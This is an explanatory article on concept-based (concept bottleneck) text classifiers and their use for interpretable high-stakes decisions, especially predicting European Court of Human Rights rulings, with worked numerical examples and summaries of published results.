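# Concept-Based Models for High-Stakes Text Classification and Legal Decision Support

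## Why are opaque text classifiers a problem when decisions affect people?

Concept-based models are text classifiers that score a document on properties described in plain language, such as "the authorities were inactive for long periods", and then choose a label using only those scores. Researchers propose them as an interpretable alternative to black-box classifiers for uses where a wrong label harms somebody, mainly in content moderation, medicine and law. Black-box classifiers choose a label using internal values that people cannot read.

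Text classification means sorting documents into fixed categories, as a spam filter does with emails. To build a classifier, developers collect documents that people have labelled and run a learning algorithm, which adjusts the classifier's parameters (its internal numbers) until the outputs match the labels as often as possible. In a simple classifier, each parameter is the weight of one word or phrase, so anyone can look up which words count toward which label. Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, have millions of parameters or more, and a single one seldom means anything by itself. As a result, even an expert who inspects the model cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, borrow the term "inference opacity" for this problem.

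Opacity hardly matters in a spam filter, but it matters in high-stakes uses, where an error can harm a person's health, liberty, livelihood or rights. On a social media platform, a classifier that mislabels a report of abuse as abuse silences the victim. In a hospital, a classifier that screens clinical notes for signs of sepsis can miss a patient who needs treatment within hours. In law, a classifier that wrongly predicts from the facts of a complaint that a court will reject it may lead a lawyer to drop a good case.

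A model can make such errors even when its average accuracy is good. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word identified the equipment and was unrelated to the medical content. Such a model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital changes its machines.

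### Predicting what a court will decide

Legal outcome prediction, also called legal judgment prediction, means predicting a court's decision from a text describing the case. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) suggested that lawyers could use such models to estimate their chances, and human rights organisations could use them to look for bias in judicial decisions.

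Much of the testing relies on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a European state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court publishes its judgments in an open database, HUDOC, and they follow a standard structure. They set out the facts in numbered paragraphs, then give the Court's assessment and its ruling on whether the state violated the articles in dispute. A program can therefore extract the facts as input and use the ruling as the label.

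The first collection, which Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues published in 2016, held 584 cases on Articles 3, 6 and 8 of the Convention, according to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022). Their classifier used word sequences and topics, and was right in 79% of cases on a set with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, where guessing gives 50%. Critics objected that the sample was small, and *The Judge Variable* (2025) records that similar methods scored lower on larger collections. The test was also lenient because Aletras and colleagues split their cases at random instead of by date, as *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) points out, so the classifier could learn from later cases than the ones it had to predict.

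The 2019 collection by Chalkidis and colleagues contains about 11,500 cases, with judgments up to 2013 used for training and development and those from 2014 to 2018 for testing. Their best model, a version of the neural language model BERT adapted to long documents, reached an F1 score of 82.0 when predicting whether the state had violated any article, compared with 71.8 for a linear classifier that counted words and phrases. (F1 balances false alarms against missed cases, and 100 is perfect.) On the harder task of predicting which articles the state had violated, the best score was 60.0.

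In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) then released about 11,000 cases with more detailed labels. They added the articles that the applicants alleged had been violated, since the Court rules only on those, and rationales, which are passages of the input offered as the ground for a decision. Most of the rationales come from the Court's cross-references to paragraphs of the facts. A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs by hand for 50 test cases.

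The networks were more accurate than word counting but harder to interpret. In 2019 Chalkidis and colleagues examined which words one of their networks weighted most in a case about police beatings. These included "concussion" and "bruises", but also "Kharkiv" and the name of a police station there. When they replaced all names with neutral tags, the best model lost about two points of F1, which suggests that it had been using the people and places involved as well as what happened. They concluded that such word weights were far from a justification that lawyers could trust.

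A readable model can show where a score comes from. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Researchers can rarely obtain the documents that parties file before a hearing, so they predict outcomes from judgments, which judges write once they know the result. The best classifier was a linear model over three-word phrases, and its weights showed that phrases such as "claimant failed to" counted heavily toward a loss. With the help of a language model, Watson and colleagues identified 200 phrases, 4% of the vocabulary, that revealed the outcome. A classifier restricted to those phrases scored 56.1, compared with 62.3 for the full version and about 51 for legal experts who had only the same case summaries. A classifier retrained without them still scored 61.6, so other phrases also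 helped predict the outcome. It is less certain how many of those were legitimate signals, because a law professor who checked a sample agreed with the language model's sorting only 53% of the time, and the remaining vocabulary may have included other phrases that revealed the outcome.

Recent language models write out their reasoning, but this does not remove the problem of opacity. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent ECtHR cases on freedom of expression and asked for a legal assessment and a prediction. Over 22 cases, the model agreed with the Court 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt, a difference of one case. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%. Law students rated the assessments more comprehensive when the prompt spelled out the Court's method (4.45 out of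 5, against 3.95), but the predictions did not improve. The written assessment is also distinct from the computation behind it. GPT-5.4 used an average of between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens (word fragments) per case for internal reasoning that OpenAI does not disclose.

### What courts use in 2026

Few courts let software decide cases. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, note that the EU's AI Act forbids outright delegation of judgment to language models and that other jurisdictions have tried such delegation only tentatively. But courts in Shenzhen already have language models that assist judges, and Israel is introducing a tool for its judges.

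The rules judiciaries have drawn up allow AI to assist judges but not to decide cases. Quebec's courts introduced guidelines after the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision cited non-existent cases. According to the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the guidelines let judges use generative AI to revise or translate their own text and to find information within specified sources, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine an outcome or draft reasons. Scottish Legal News, in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, reported that England and Wales took a similar position in October 2026, allowing AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) found that South African judges were already using AI, in one instance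 to reconcile car payments, while the judiciary's draft policy was still unfinished.

Most of these permitted uses are search, editing and translation, and a judge can check the results against something outside the software, for example by confirming that a cited case exists. A predicted outcome can't be checked this way before the ruling, so the user has to ask how the model arrived at it. According to *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), law firms nonetheless use prediction software to advise clients on the risks of a lawsuit, and American authorities consult predicted reoffending rates in parole and detention decisions. Concept-based models also make predictions, so the case for them depends on whether people can examine how they reach them.

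### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Developers can make a classifier's decisions explainable in two ways. They can keep the opaque model and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the decision given afterwards. Or they can build an inherently interpretable model, whose own computation people can read as its explanation.

For text, post-hoc explanations usually highlight words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the common form, in which a method takes an input of *n* tokens and returns *n* scores, each estimating how much one token mattered to the prediction. The simplest technique deletes or masks a token and measures how much the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input and takes the scores from that model. Shapley methods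 add a token to many different combinations of the others and average the resulting changes in the output.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explanations of black-box models. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, nobody would need the black box. An explanation kept alongside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users do not know where. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a person reading one explanation cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

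Matching outputs would not be enough either, because two models can agree while using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated COMPAS, found that its own model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, and COMPAS may have used only those two. Highlights have a related weakness, because they show which parts of the input a model used but not how it used them. In one image classifier, the regions highlighted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" were nearly the same.

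She also worries that many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which they are supposed to factor in themselves. A transparent score would let them see the omission. As a remedy, she suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would restrict black boxes only to the extent that she is right that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

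The argument from fidelity proves that some error is unavoidable, but Hatherley and colleagues object that it does little to show how large the error is or whether it matters. They point out that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on those experts anyway. An approximate account can still help. In one study they cite, teams of radiologists and AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with highlighted images than with the black box alone, because the doctors got better at telling when to overrule it. In another, post-hoc explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that explanations of single decisions can reveal patterns that a description of the whole model misses. Rudin herself concedes that even a post-hoc explanation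 would have exposed the "portable" error.

The experimental results are mixed. Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine, or made the human and the AI together perform worse than they did without explanations. The reply still shows that an imperfect explanation can be useful for a purpose such as catching a model's mistakes, where an average improvement across many patients is a real gain. This argument carries less weight in law, because someone who challenges a decision needs the ground on which it rested, and an explanation that helps on average may be false in their case.

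### Faithfulness and trust

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They consider a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

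An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misdescribed the model. The radiology result can be read the same way. Similarly, if a model's rationale matches paragraphs a lawyer marked by hand, like those in the 2021 ECtHR collection, this shows that the rationale is plausible to a lawyer but doesn't establish that it is faithful.

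A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. One common method is to erase the passages that an explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes, then keep only those passages and check whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to pass every such test and propose asking how faithful it is, for which models and which inputs. They apply the same standard to models described as inherently interpretable. Researchers used to read attention weights, which set how much emphasis a neural network gives each part of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading. Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness, and part of Sun's 2026 thesis is a framework for checking whether existing tests are reliable.

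*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) shows why explanations should not aim only to build trust, the benefit their advocates often cite. A user trusts a system when they believe it will do a particular thing and accept a risk on that basis. The system is trustworthy if it can in fact do that thing, which the paper calls the contract. Either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted only when trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the system can do would change how far people trust it. A user who trusts a system because its interface is attractive has unwarranted trust, even if the model happens to be good.

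Warranted trust can come from seeing a system perform well on cases similar to those it will face, or from understanding its reasoning and finding it sound. Interpretable models are meant to support the second kind of trust, but only among users who know enough to judge the reasoning. The definition of warranted trust also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, secretly make the model worse, and measure their trust again. If trust does not change, it was not based on the model's quality.

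The contract has to be explicit, because a system can meet one contract and violate another. For example, a classifier that relies on the phrase "claimant failed to" can predict tribunal rulings well as long as its input comes from finished judgments, but it violates a contract to rely only on grounds that a tribunal may consider.

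## How does a concept-based classifier reach a decision?

The usual design for a concept-based classifier is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on X-rays and photographs. Researchers had already used the idea in 2009, in recognisers for faces and animals that predicted attributes first and then used them to predict the label. Neural networks trained straight from image to label soon overtook these recognisers in accuracy, but Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could have the same two-step structure.

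The concept predictor *g* turns a text *x* into concept scores *c* = *g*(*x*), and the label predictor *f* turns those scores into a label *y* = *f*(*c*). The whole model is therefore *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). Because *f* receives only the scores, two texts with the same scores always get the same label, even if they differ in other ways.

### An example from human rights law

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a court hearing "within a reasonable time". In the August 2024 edition of its guide to the article, the European Court of Human Rights lists four criteria for deciding whether proceedings took too long: the complexity of the case, the applicant's conduct, the authorities' conduct, and what was at stake for the applicant. Calvez and Regis (2018), in *Length of court proceedings in the member states*, report that complexity and delays by the applicant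 can excuse the state, that inactivity by the authorities counts against it, and that the Court expects more speed when a case affects something like the applicant's job, health or family life.

Suppose a worker complains that the national courts took seven years to decide an unfair dismissal claim. The concept predictor scores the facts from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The label predictor then multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The case and all the numbers are invented.

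| Concept | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex case | −1.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Delay by the applicant | −2.0 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Inactive authorities | +3.0 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| Much at stake | +1.0 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Total | | | 0.0 |

This kind of label predictor is a logistic regression. The total is the log-odds of a violation, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts it into a probability. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, positive totals give a higher probability, and negative totals give a lower one.

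Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a concept-based text classifier to separate phishing emails from legitimate ones. A pretrained neural network turns each email into a list of numbers. Six small classifiers use that list to detect concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and a logistic regression combines their outputs. The model labelled 92.3% of the test emails correctly.

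### Hard and soft scores

The scores in the table are soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. Most published models use continuous scores, according to *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026). An intermediate score can express either doubt about whether a concept is present or the degree to which it is present. A 0.8 for "inactive authorities" could mean that the authorities were probably inactive, or that they were certainly inactive for much of the time. A lawyer would treat those situations differently, so developers need to say which one the score measures.

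Hard scores are either 0 or 1. If the developers rounded the scores in the example, "complex case" would become 0 and the other three would become 1. Rounding alone would raise the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Hard scores are easier to check because each one is a plain claim about the case, but they discard any uncertainty. Soft scores preserve it, but their exact values can also carry information about the label that is not part of the concept's meaning, which researchers call leakage.

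### Training the two parts

To train a concept bottleneck model in the standard way, developers need examples annotated with both the concepts and the label. For the Article 6 model, someone would have to read past cases and record whether the applicant caused delay, whether the authorities were inactive, and so on. Once trained, the model needs only the text. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

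In independent training, developers train *g* to reproduce the annotators' concept scores and separately train *f* to predict the label from those same annotations. They connect the two parts only afterwards. In sequential training, they train *g* first and then train *f* on the scores that *g* produces, including its mistakes. In joint training, they adjust both parts at once to minimise a single quantity, summed over all training cases. With four concepts it is:

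*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ × [*L*(*g*₁(*x*), *c*₁) + *L*(*g*₂(*x*), *c*₂) + *L*(*g*₃(*x*), *c*₃) + *L*(*g*₄(*x*), *c*₄)]

Here *L* is a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the correct value. The first term is the label loss and the bracket is the concept loss. Developers choose λ to set how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches 0, the four internal numbers lose their tie to the concepts and the model becomes an ordinary black box. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that its results depend heavily on the choice of λ.

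The training method also affects what the weights mean. With independent training, the −2.0 for "delay by the applicant" describes how such delay relates to outcomes in the annotated cases. With sequential training, *f* adapts to the errors of *g*. If *g* often counted delays that other people caused as delay by the applicant, *f* would probably learn a weight closer to zero, which would partly reflect the score's unreliability. With joint training, *g* can change too, so the score may no longer match what the annotators meant. Independent training therefore suits users who want the weights to show how much each criterion matters, and Bogani and colleagues used it for their email model.

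### Explaining, correcting and finding faults

Knab and colleagues list three advantages over a black box: explanation, intervention and easier fault-finding. In the example, the last column of the table is the explanation. The authorities' inactivity added 2.4 to the log-odds of a violation, and the applicant's delay subtracted 1.8. The model added up these same numbers, so they are faithful to *f* by construction, unlike a post-hoc explanation.

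The explanation doesn't cover *g*, which is usually a neural network or a language model. Nobody can see why *g* gave "delay by the applicant" a score of 0.9, and Knab and colleagues call this "selective interpretability". But the user now has a narrower question to answer, whether the applicant caused the delay, and can check the case file.

Suppose a lawyer finds that the employer had requested all the adjournments. The lawyer sets "delay by the applicant" to 0, and the model runs *f* again with the corrected score. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1.8 and the probability from 0.50 to about 0.86. This kind of correction is called an intervention and requires no retraining.

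An intervention changes a score inside the model, not the facts that the score describes. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong score for swelling can therefore improve the prediction. Likewise, the 0.86 is the model's output for a case in which the applicant caused no delay, not evidence of what the Court would have decided if this applicant had behaved differently.

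*Measuring What Matters* (2026) points out that the value of interventions depends on which concepts and cases people examine. For example, changing "complex case" from 0.2 to 0 would raise the probability only to 0.57, whereas changing "inactive authorities" from 0.8 to 0 would lower it to 0.08. A lawyer with little time can use the weights to find the influential scores and check those first.

The two-part structure also helps locate faults. If a prediction is wrong and one of the scores contradicts the file, the error is at least partly in *g*, and more annotated examples of that concept may help. If all the scores are right, the problem is in the weights or the list of concepts.

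The example has both of these problems. According to the Court's guide, an applicant's conduct cannot by itself justify periods of inactivity. But when the authorities were inactive and the other three scores are 0, the model gives a probability of 0.88, which falls to 0.50 if the applicant also caused delay. The applicant's conduct then offsets most of the effect of the authorities' inactivity. Calvez and Regis note that complexity and the applicant's conduct excuse the state only if the authorities were diligent enough. Simple addition can't express that condition. Developers could instead multiply both excuses by one minus the score for "inactive authorities", so that the excuses count only to the extent that the authorities were active. In the original case, that would give 0.84 even before the lawyer's correction.

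The list of concepts also leaves out how long the proceedings lasted. Calvez and Regis found that the Court has generally accepted up to two years per level of court in ordinary cases, and almost never more than eight years in total in complex ones. If the four scores matched, the example model would give the same probability to proceedings of one year and of ten years. The list lacks completeness, meaning it doesn't hold all the information needed to predict the label. Correcting scores cannot fix this, so the developers would have to add a concept for duration.

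### What Koh and colleagues found

The 2020 experiments covered two image tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, and the model had to grade the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other used 11,788 photographs of birds, and the model had to identify one of 200 species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

On the X-rays, the concept models were slightly more accurate than a standard network. The typical error (root mean square error, on a scale of grades from 0 to 3) was 0.418 with joint or sequential training, 0.435 with independent training and 0.441 for the standard network. Trained on a quarter of the data, the sequential model did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On the bird photographs, the standard network misclassified 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for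 the sequential and independent models.

The X-ray task suited the method because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade. Article 6 cases are similar in that the Court names its criteria, but it weighs them in the circumstances of each case and publishes no formula.

Koh and colleagues tested interventions by replacing predicted scores with the annotated ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after the researchers corrected several groups of attributes. More recent image models follow the same pattern. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose with each additional group of concepts corrected.

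These corrections were simulated, not made by people. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. The results show that the models can use correct information, but the simulations did not test whether users would supply it.

Interventions also failed when Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01. Replacing its scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse, because the scores no longer matched the named concepts closely enough. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were corrected. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other methods because *f* had learned from true values and then had to work with predicted ones. Developers who want to let users correct scores should therefore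 test corrections on annotated cases first, since good accuracy without corrections doesn't show that corrections will help.

The format of the scores also affected how well corrections worked. In the joint and sequential bird models, *f* received logits, unbounded numbers that a formula converts into probabilities. No single logit corresponds to "present", so Koh and colleagues had to correct a score by substituting a typical high or low value. Corrections worked better in a joint model that used probabilities, but it misclassified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits.

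A bottleneck doesn't guarantee that people can read the second step. The label predictor for the X-rays was a small three-layer neural network, so it had no table of weights like the one above. Users could change a concept's score and see how the output changed, but they could not see directly how the concepts combined. When Koh and colleagues replaced the network with a linear predictor, accuracy before corrections stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain. This is awkward for a legal tool because the more readable version benefited less from corrections.

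Koh and colleagues also tested the effect of misleading cues. They pasted each species of bird onto a particular kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and the joint concept model 48.2%. Concepts such as wing colour occur across many species, and therefore many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting them. The networks that Chalkidis and colleagues trained on Strasbourg cases appeared to use place names, and a legal concept model might gain in the same way by relying on them less. But an error rate of 48.2% is still high, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to bring such a benefit.

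Most later research has continued to use images. Knab and colleagues found that more than 80% of the papers they surveyed used only images, so much of what researchers know about these models comes from outside text classification.

### Looking for concepts in a finished model

Unlike concept bottleneck models, some methods look for concepts inside a black box after training. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes one such method, which uses concept activation vectors. An analyst collects inputs that show a concept and random inputs for comparison, then records the network's activations (its internal values) at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and the direction at right angles to its boundary represents the concept. In the Article 6 example, the analyst would collect descriptions of cases with inactive authorities, find the corresponding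 direction, and measure how sensitive the network's predictions are to movement along it.

Sparse autoencoders do not need example sets. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, apply them to language models that classify sentences. An autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations **h** into a longer list of numbers **z**, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild **h** from **z**:

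**z** = σ(*W*₁**h** + *b*₁), **ĥ** = *W*₂**z** + *b*₂

The *W*s and *b*s are learned parameters, σ is a function that helps keep most entries of **z** at zero, and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. Each entry of **z** is a candidate concept that starts out unnamed. A person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most and suggests a name.

Le Bail and colleagues check whether the concepts matter to the classifier by replacing **h** with **ĥ** and counting how often the prediction stays the same. They also remove one concept at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. In tests on seven language models, their version found more coherent concepts than the alternatives but ranked second for how strongly its concepts influenced predictions.

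Both methods leave the decision to the original network, which may use information that none of the discovered concepts captures. They can also fail to find the concepts that people care about. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover their clinical concepts from the standard X-ray network, with a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. They also noted that even if an analyst finds a concept in a finished network, it is unclear how to change that concept alone and see the effect on the prediction.

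*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for users to correct concepts in a network that has already been trained. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict concepts from the network's activations. When a user corrects a concept, an algorithm searches for activations that are close to the original ones but lead the probe to predict the corrected value. The rest of the network then computes a new prediction from the edited activations. The method needs concept labels for only a small set of examples. The researchers also trained chest X-ray classifiers further to respond to these edits. Corrections then improved those classifiers more than they improved concept bottleneck models.

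Black boxes can now accept corrections too, but a concept bottleneck model still differs because its decisions depend only on the named scores and, if the label predictor is simple enough, people can read how much each score counts. A lawyer who corrected "delay by the applicant" in an edited black box would get a new probability, but would not know how much weight the delay had carried or what else had influenced the result.

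## Where do the concepts come from when nobody has labelled them?

Text collections rarely come with the list of concepts and the concept labels that standard training requires. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which describes a network with concept scores at several layers, lists both requirements as limitations of the original models.

Tan, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)* that an annotator may have to read an entire text to label one concept in it. Checking the wing colour of a bird in a photograph takes only a glance. The Article 6 model has only four concepts, but a collection of 11,500 cases would still need 46,000 labels, most of which would require an annotator with legal training. Choosing which concepts to label can also be difficult. The Strasbourg court publishes its criteria for lengthy proceedings,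 but no authority has set a list of reasons why patients return to hospital.

Since 2023, researchers have mostly handled missing concept labels by having a language model name the concepts, score the texts, or do both. The early methods used ChatGPT and GPT-4, which newer models have since outperformed. The accuracy figures from that work are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still build on its procedures.

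### Extending a small set of human labels

Tan and colleagues begin with a dataset that people have partly labelled. One of their tests uses CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews with human labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. They give ChatGPT these concepts as examples and ask it to propose more. ChatGPT then labels the reviews for all the concepts, producing many more labels than the annotators did, though its labels are less reliable.

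If the network trained on both kinds of label as equals, it would learn ChatGPT's mistakes. Tan and colleagues therefore blend the reviews in pairs. One review in each pair comes from the part that people labelled and the other from the whole collection. The network trains on a weighted average of the two:

mixed example = λ × human-labelled example + (1 − λ) × other example

Each blended example averages two reviews' internal representations in the network, their concept labels and their final labels. The human-labelled review gets a random weight λ of at least 0.5. If λ is 0.7 and only the human-labelled review praises the service, the training target for "good service" is 0.7. The concept predictor and label predictor then train jointly on the blended examples.

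With BERT as the underlying network, Tan and colleagues report 80.5% accuracy on the restaurant reviews for the black box, 77.4% for a concept model without blending and 94.4% for one with blending. On a set of film reviews, the figures were 98.9%, 97.6% and 98.2%.

The 94.4% figure is doubtful, because blending raised the accuracy of the concept scores only from 68.2% to 70.6%, which hardly explains a 17-point gain on the label. In *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) report 79.3% for the same method on CEBaB and 78.9% for BERT. The two groups may have prepared the reviews differently, but the lower figure is the safer estimate of what blending achieves.

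### Finding concepts in the model's mistakes

Text Bottleneck Models do without human concept labels altogether. In this method, which Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, introduced, GPT-4 both proposes the concepts and scores them. The program starts with an empty list and runs 30 rounds of the following steps:

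1. It looks for training texts that have similar concept scores but that the current model labels badly.
2. It shows these texts to GPT-4, along with the existing concepts, and asks for a new concept that would help tell them apart.
3. A second prompt asks GPT-4 to repair problems such as an ambiguous question.
4. GPT-4 scores the training texts on the new concept, and the program retrains a linear label predictor.
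5. The program keeps the concept only if performance on 100 of the training texts improves by more than a set threshold.

Suppose the concept list contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star review that praises both but complains about the limited menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything, so no label predictor can separate them. When GPT-4 compares the two reviews, it can propose "menu variety", which does separate them.

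Each concept has a question, a set of permitted answers, guidance on when each answer applies and a number for each. For "menu variety", the question is how the review describes the variety and originality of the menu. "Wide variety" counts as +1, "low variety" as −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" both as 0. To score a review, the program sends GPT-4 the review, the question and the guidance, then converts the answer into its number. GPT-4 needs no labelled examples of the concept.

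In this scheme, a score of 0 can mean either that the text never mentions the menu or that it says conflicting things about it. A legal tool would need to distinguish the two. In an Article 6 case, a file that does not mention the applicant's conduct differs from one in which the parties dispute who caused the delay.

Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, with 250 training examples for most. The table gives average accuracy on the nine classification datasets.

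| Model | Three sentiment tasks | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 with up to ten examples | 84.0% | 76.5% |

The comparison with BERT unfairly favors the concept model, because BERT was fine-tuned on only a few hundred examples, while the concept scores draw on GPT-4's earlier training. GPT-4 itself is a fairer baseline. The concept model scored 5.6 points higher than GPT-4 on sentiment and 2 points lower on the other tasks.

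The largest loss was in detecting fake news, where the concept model reached 75.5% and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment breaks down easily into independent parts, while in fake news one concept can depend on another. For instance, whether a claim is true may depend on when somebody made it. The Article 6 model had the same problem with excuses for delay, and adding more concepts would not solve it.

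Adding concepts one at a time also shows how much each one contributes. On Yelp reviews, the error fell sharply when "customer recommendation" was added but hardly changed after "mention of overpricing". In a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the program accepted concepts such as "hypothesis truthfulness", which concern only one of the two sentences. This exposed a known flaw in the dataset, where the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the answer. A similar list for tribunal judgments might reveal that a classifier relies on the wording judges use when a claimant loses.

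### Scoring texts by similarity

Asking a language model about every concept in every text is expensive for large collections. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) ask ChatGPT only to name the concepts, with one prompt per class. For Yelp reviews, this produced 248 concepts, including "overpriced" for the negative class.

An embedding model then scores the concept against the review. The model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts both the concept's name and the review, and the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the concept score. The calculation needs no prompt and takes a fraction of a second.

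Similarity is a loose measure of whether a concept applies. "The applicant caused no delay" and "delay by the applicant" share a subject and most of their words, so an embedding model may place them close together although one denies the other. Sun and colleagues' examples show a similar problem after training, where the film reviews that most activated "clever and unexpected humor" included one complaining that the film relied on knees in the crotch and elbows in the face.

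Sun and colleagues use the label of each training text to improve the scores. ChatGPT wrote the concepts class by class, so the program knows which class each belongs to. The program sets a score to 0 if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. A pretrained language model then learns to produce the corrected scores, and a linear label predictor learns to combine them, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

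The table shows the accuracy on four datasets with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the underlying network.

| Dataset | Concepts | Without correction | With correction | RoBERTa alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

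With the correction, the concept model matches the black box to within about half a point. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the correction. Sun and colleagues also tried having a language model, Llama 3, label the concepts for only 1,000 texts per dataset. This version beat the uncorrected similarity scores on three of the four datasets.

The correction assumes that a concept never applies to a text of another class, which is often false. A diner can call a restaurant overpriced and still give it a good review, but the program would record 0 for "overpriced". In the Article 6 example, "complex case" would belong to the class of non-violations, so the program would mark every case in which the Court found a violation as not complex, even if it was complex. A concept predictor trained on such scores learns partly to predict the outcome and adjust the concepts to fit, so some of the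 recovered accuracy probably comes from the labels and not from better concepts.

Named concepts make it easy to remove a basis for decisions that users consider unfair. When Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced" from the Yelp model, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about prices, so the deletion mostly affected the intended reviews. It found no clear price complaint in the other 21%.

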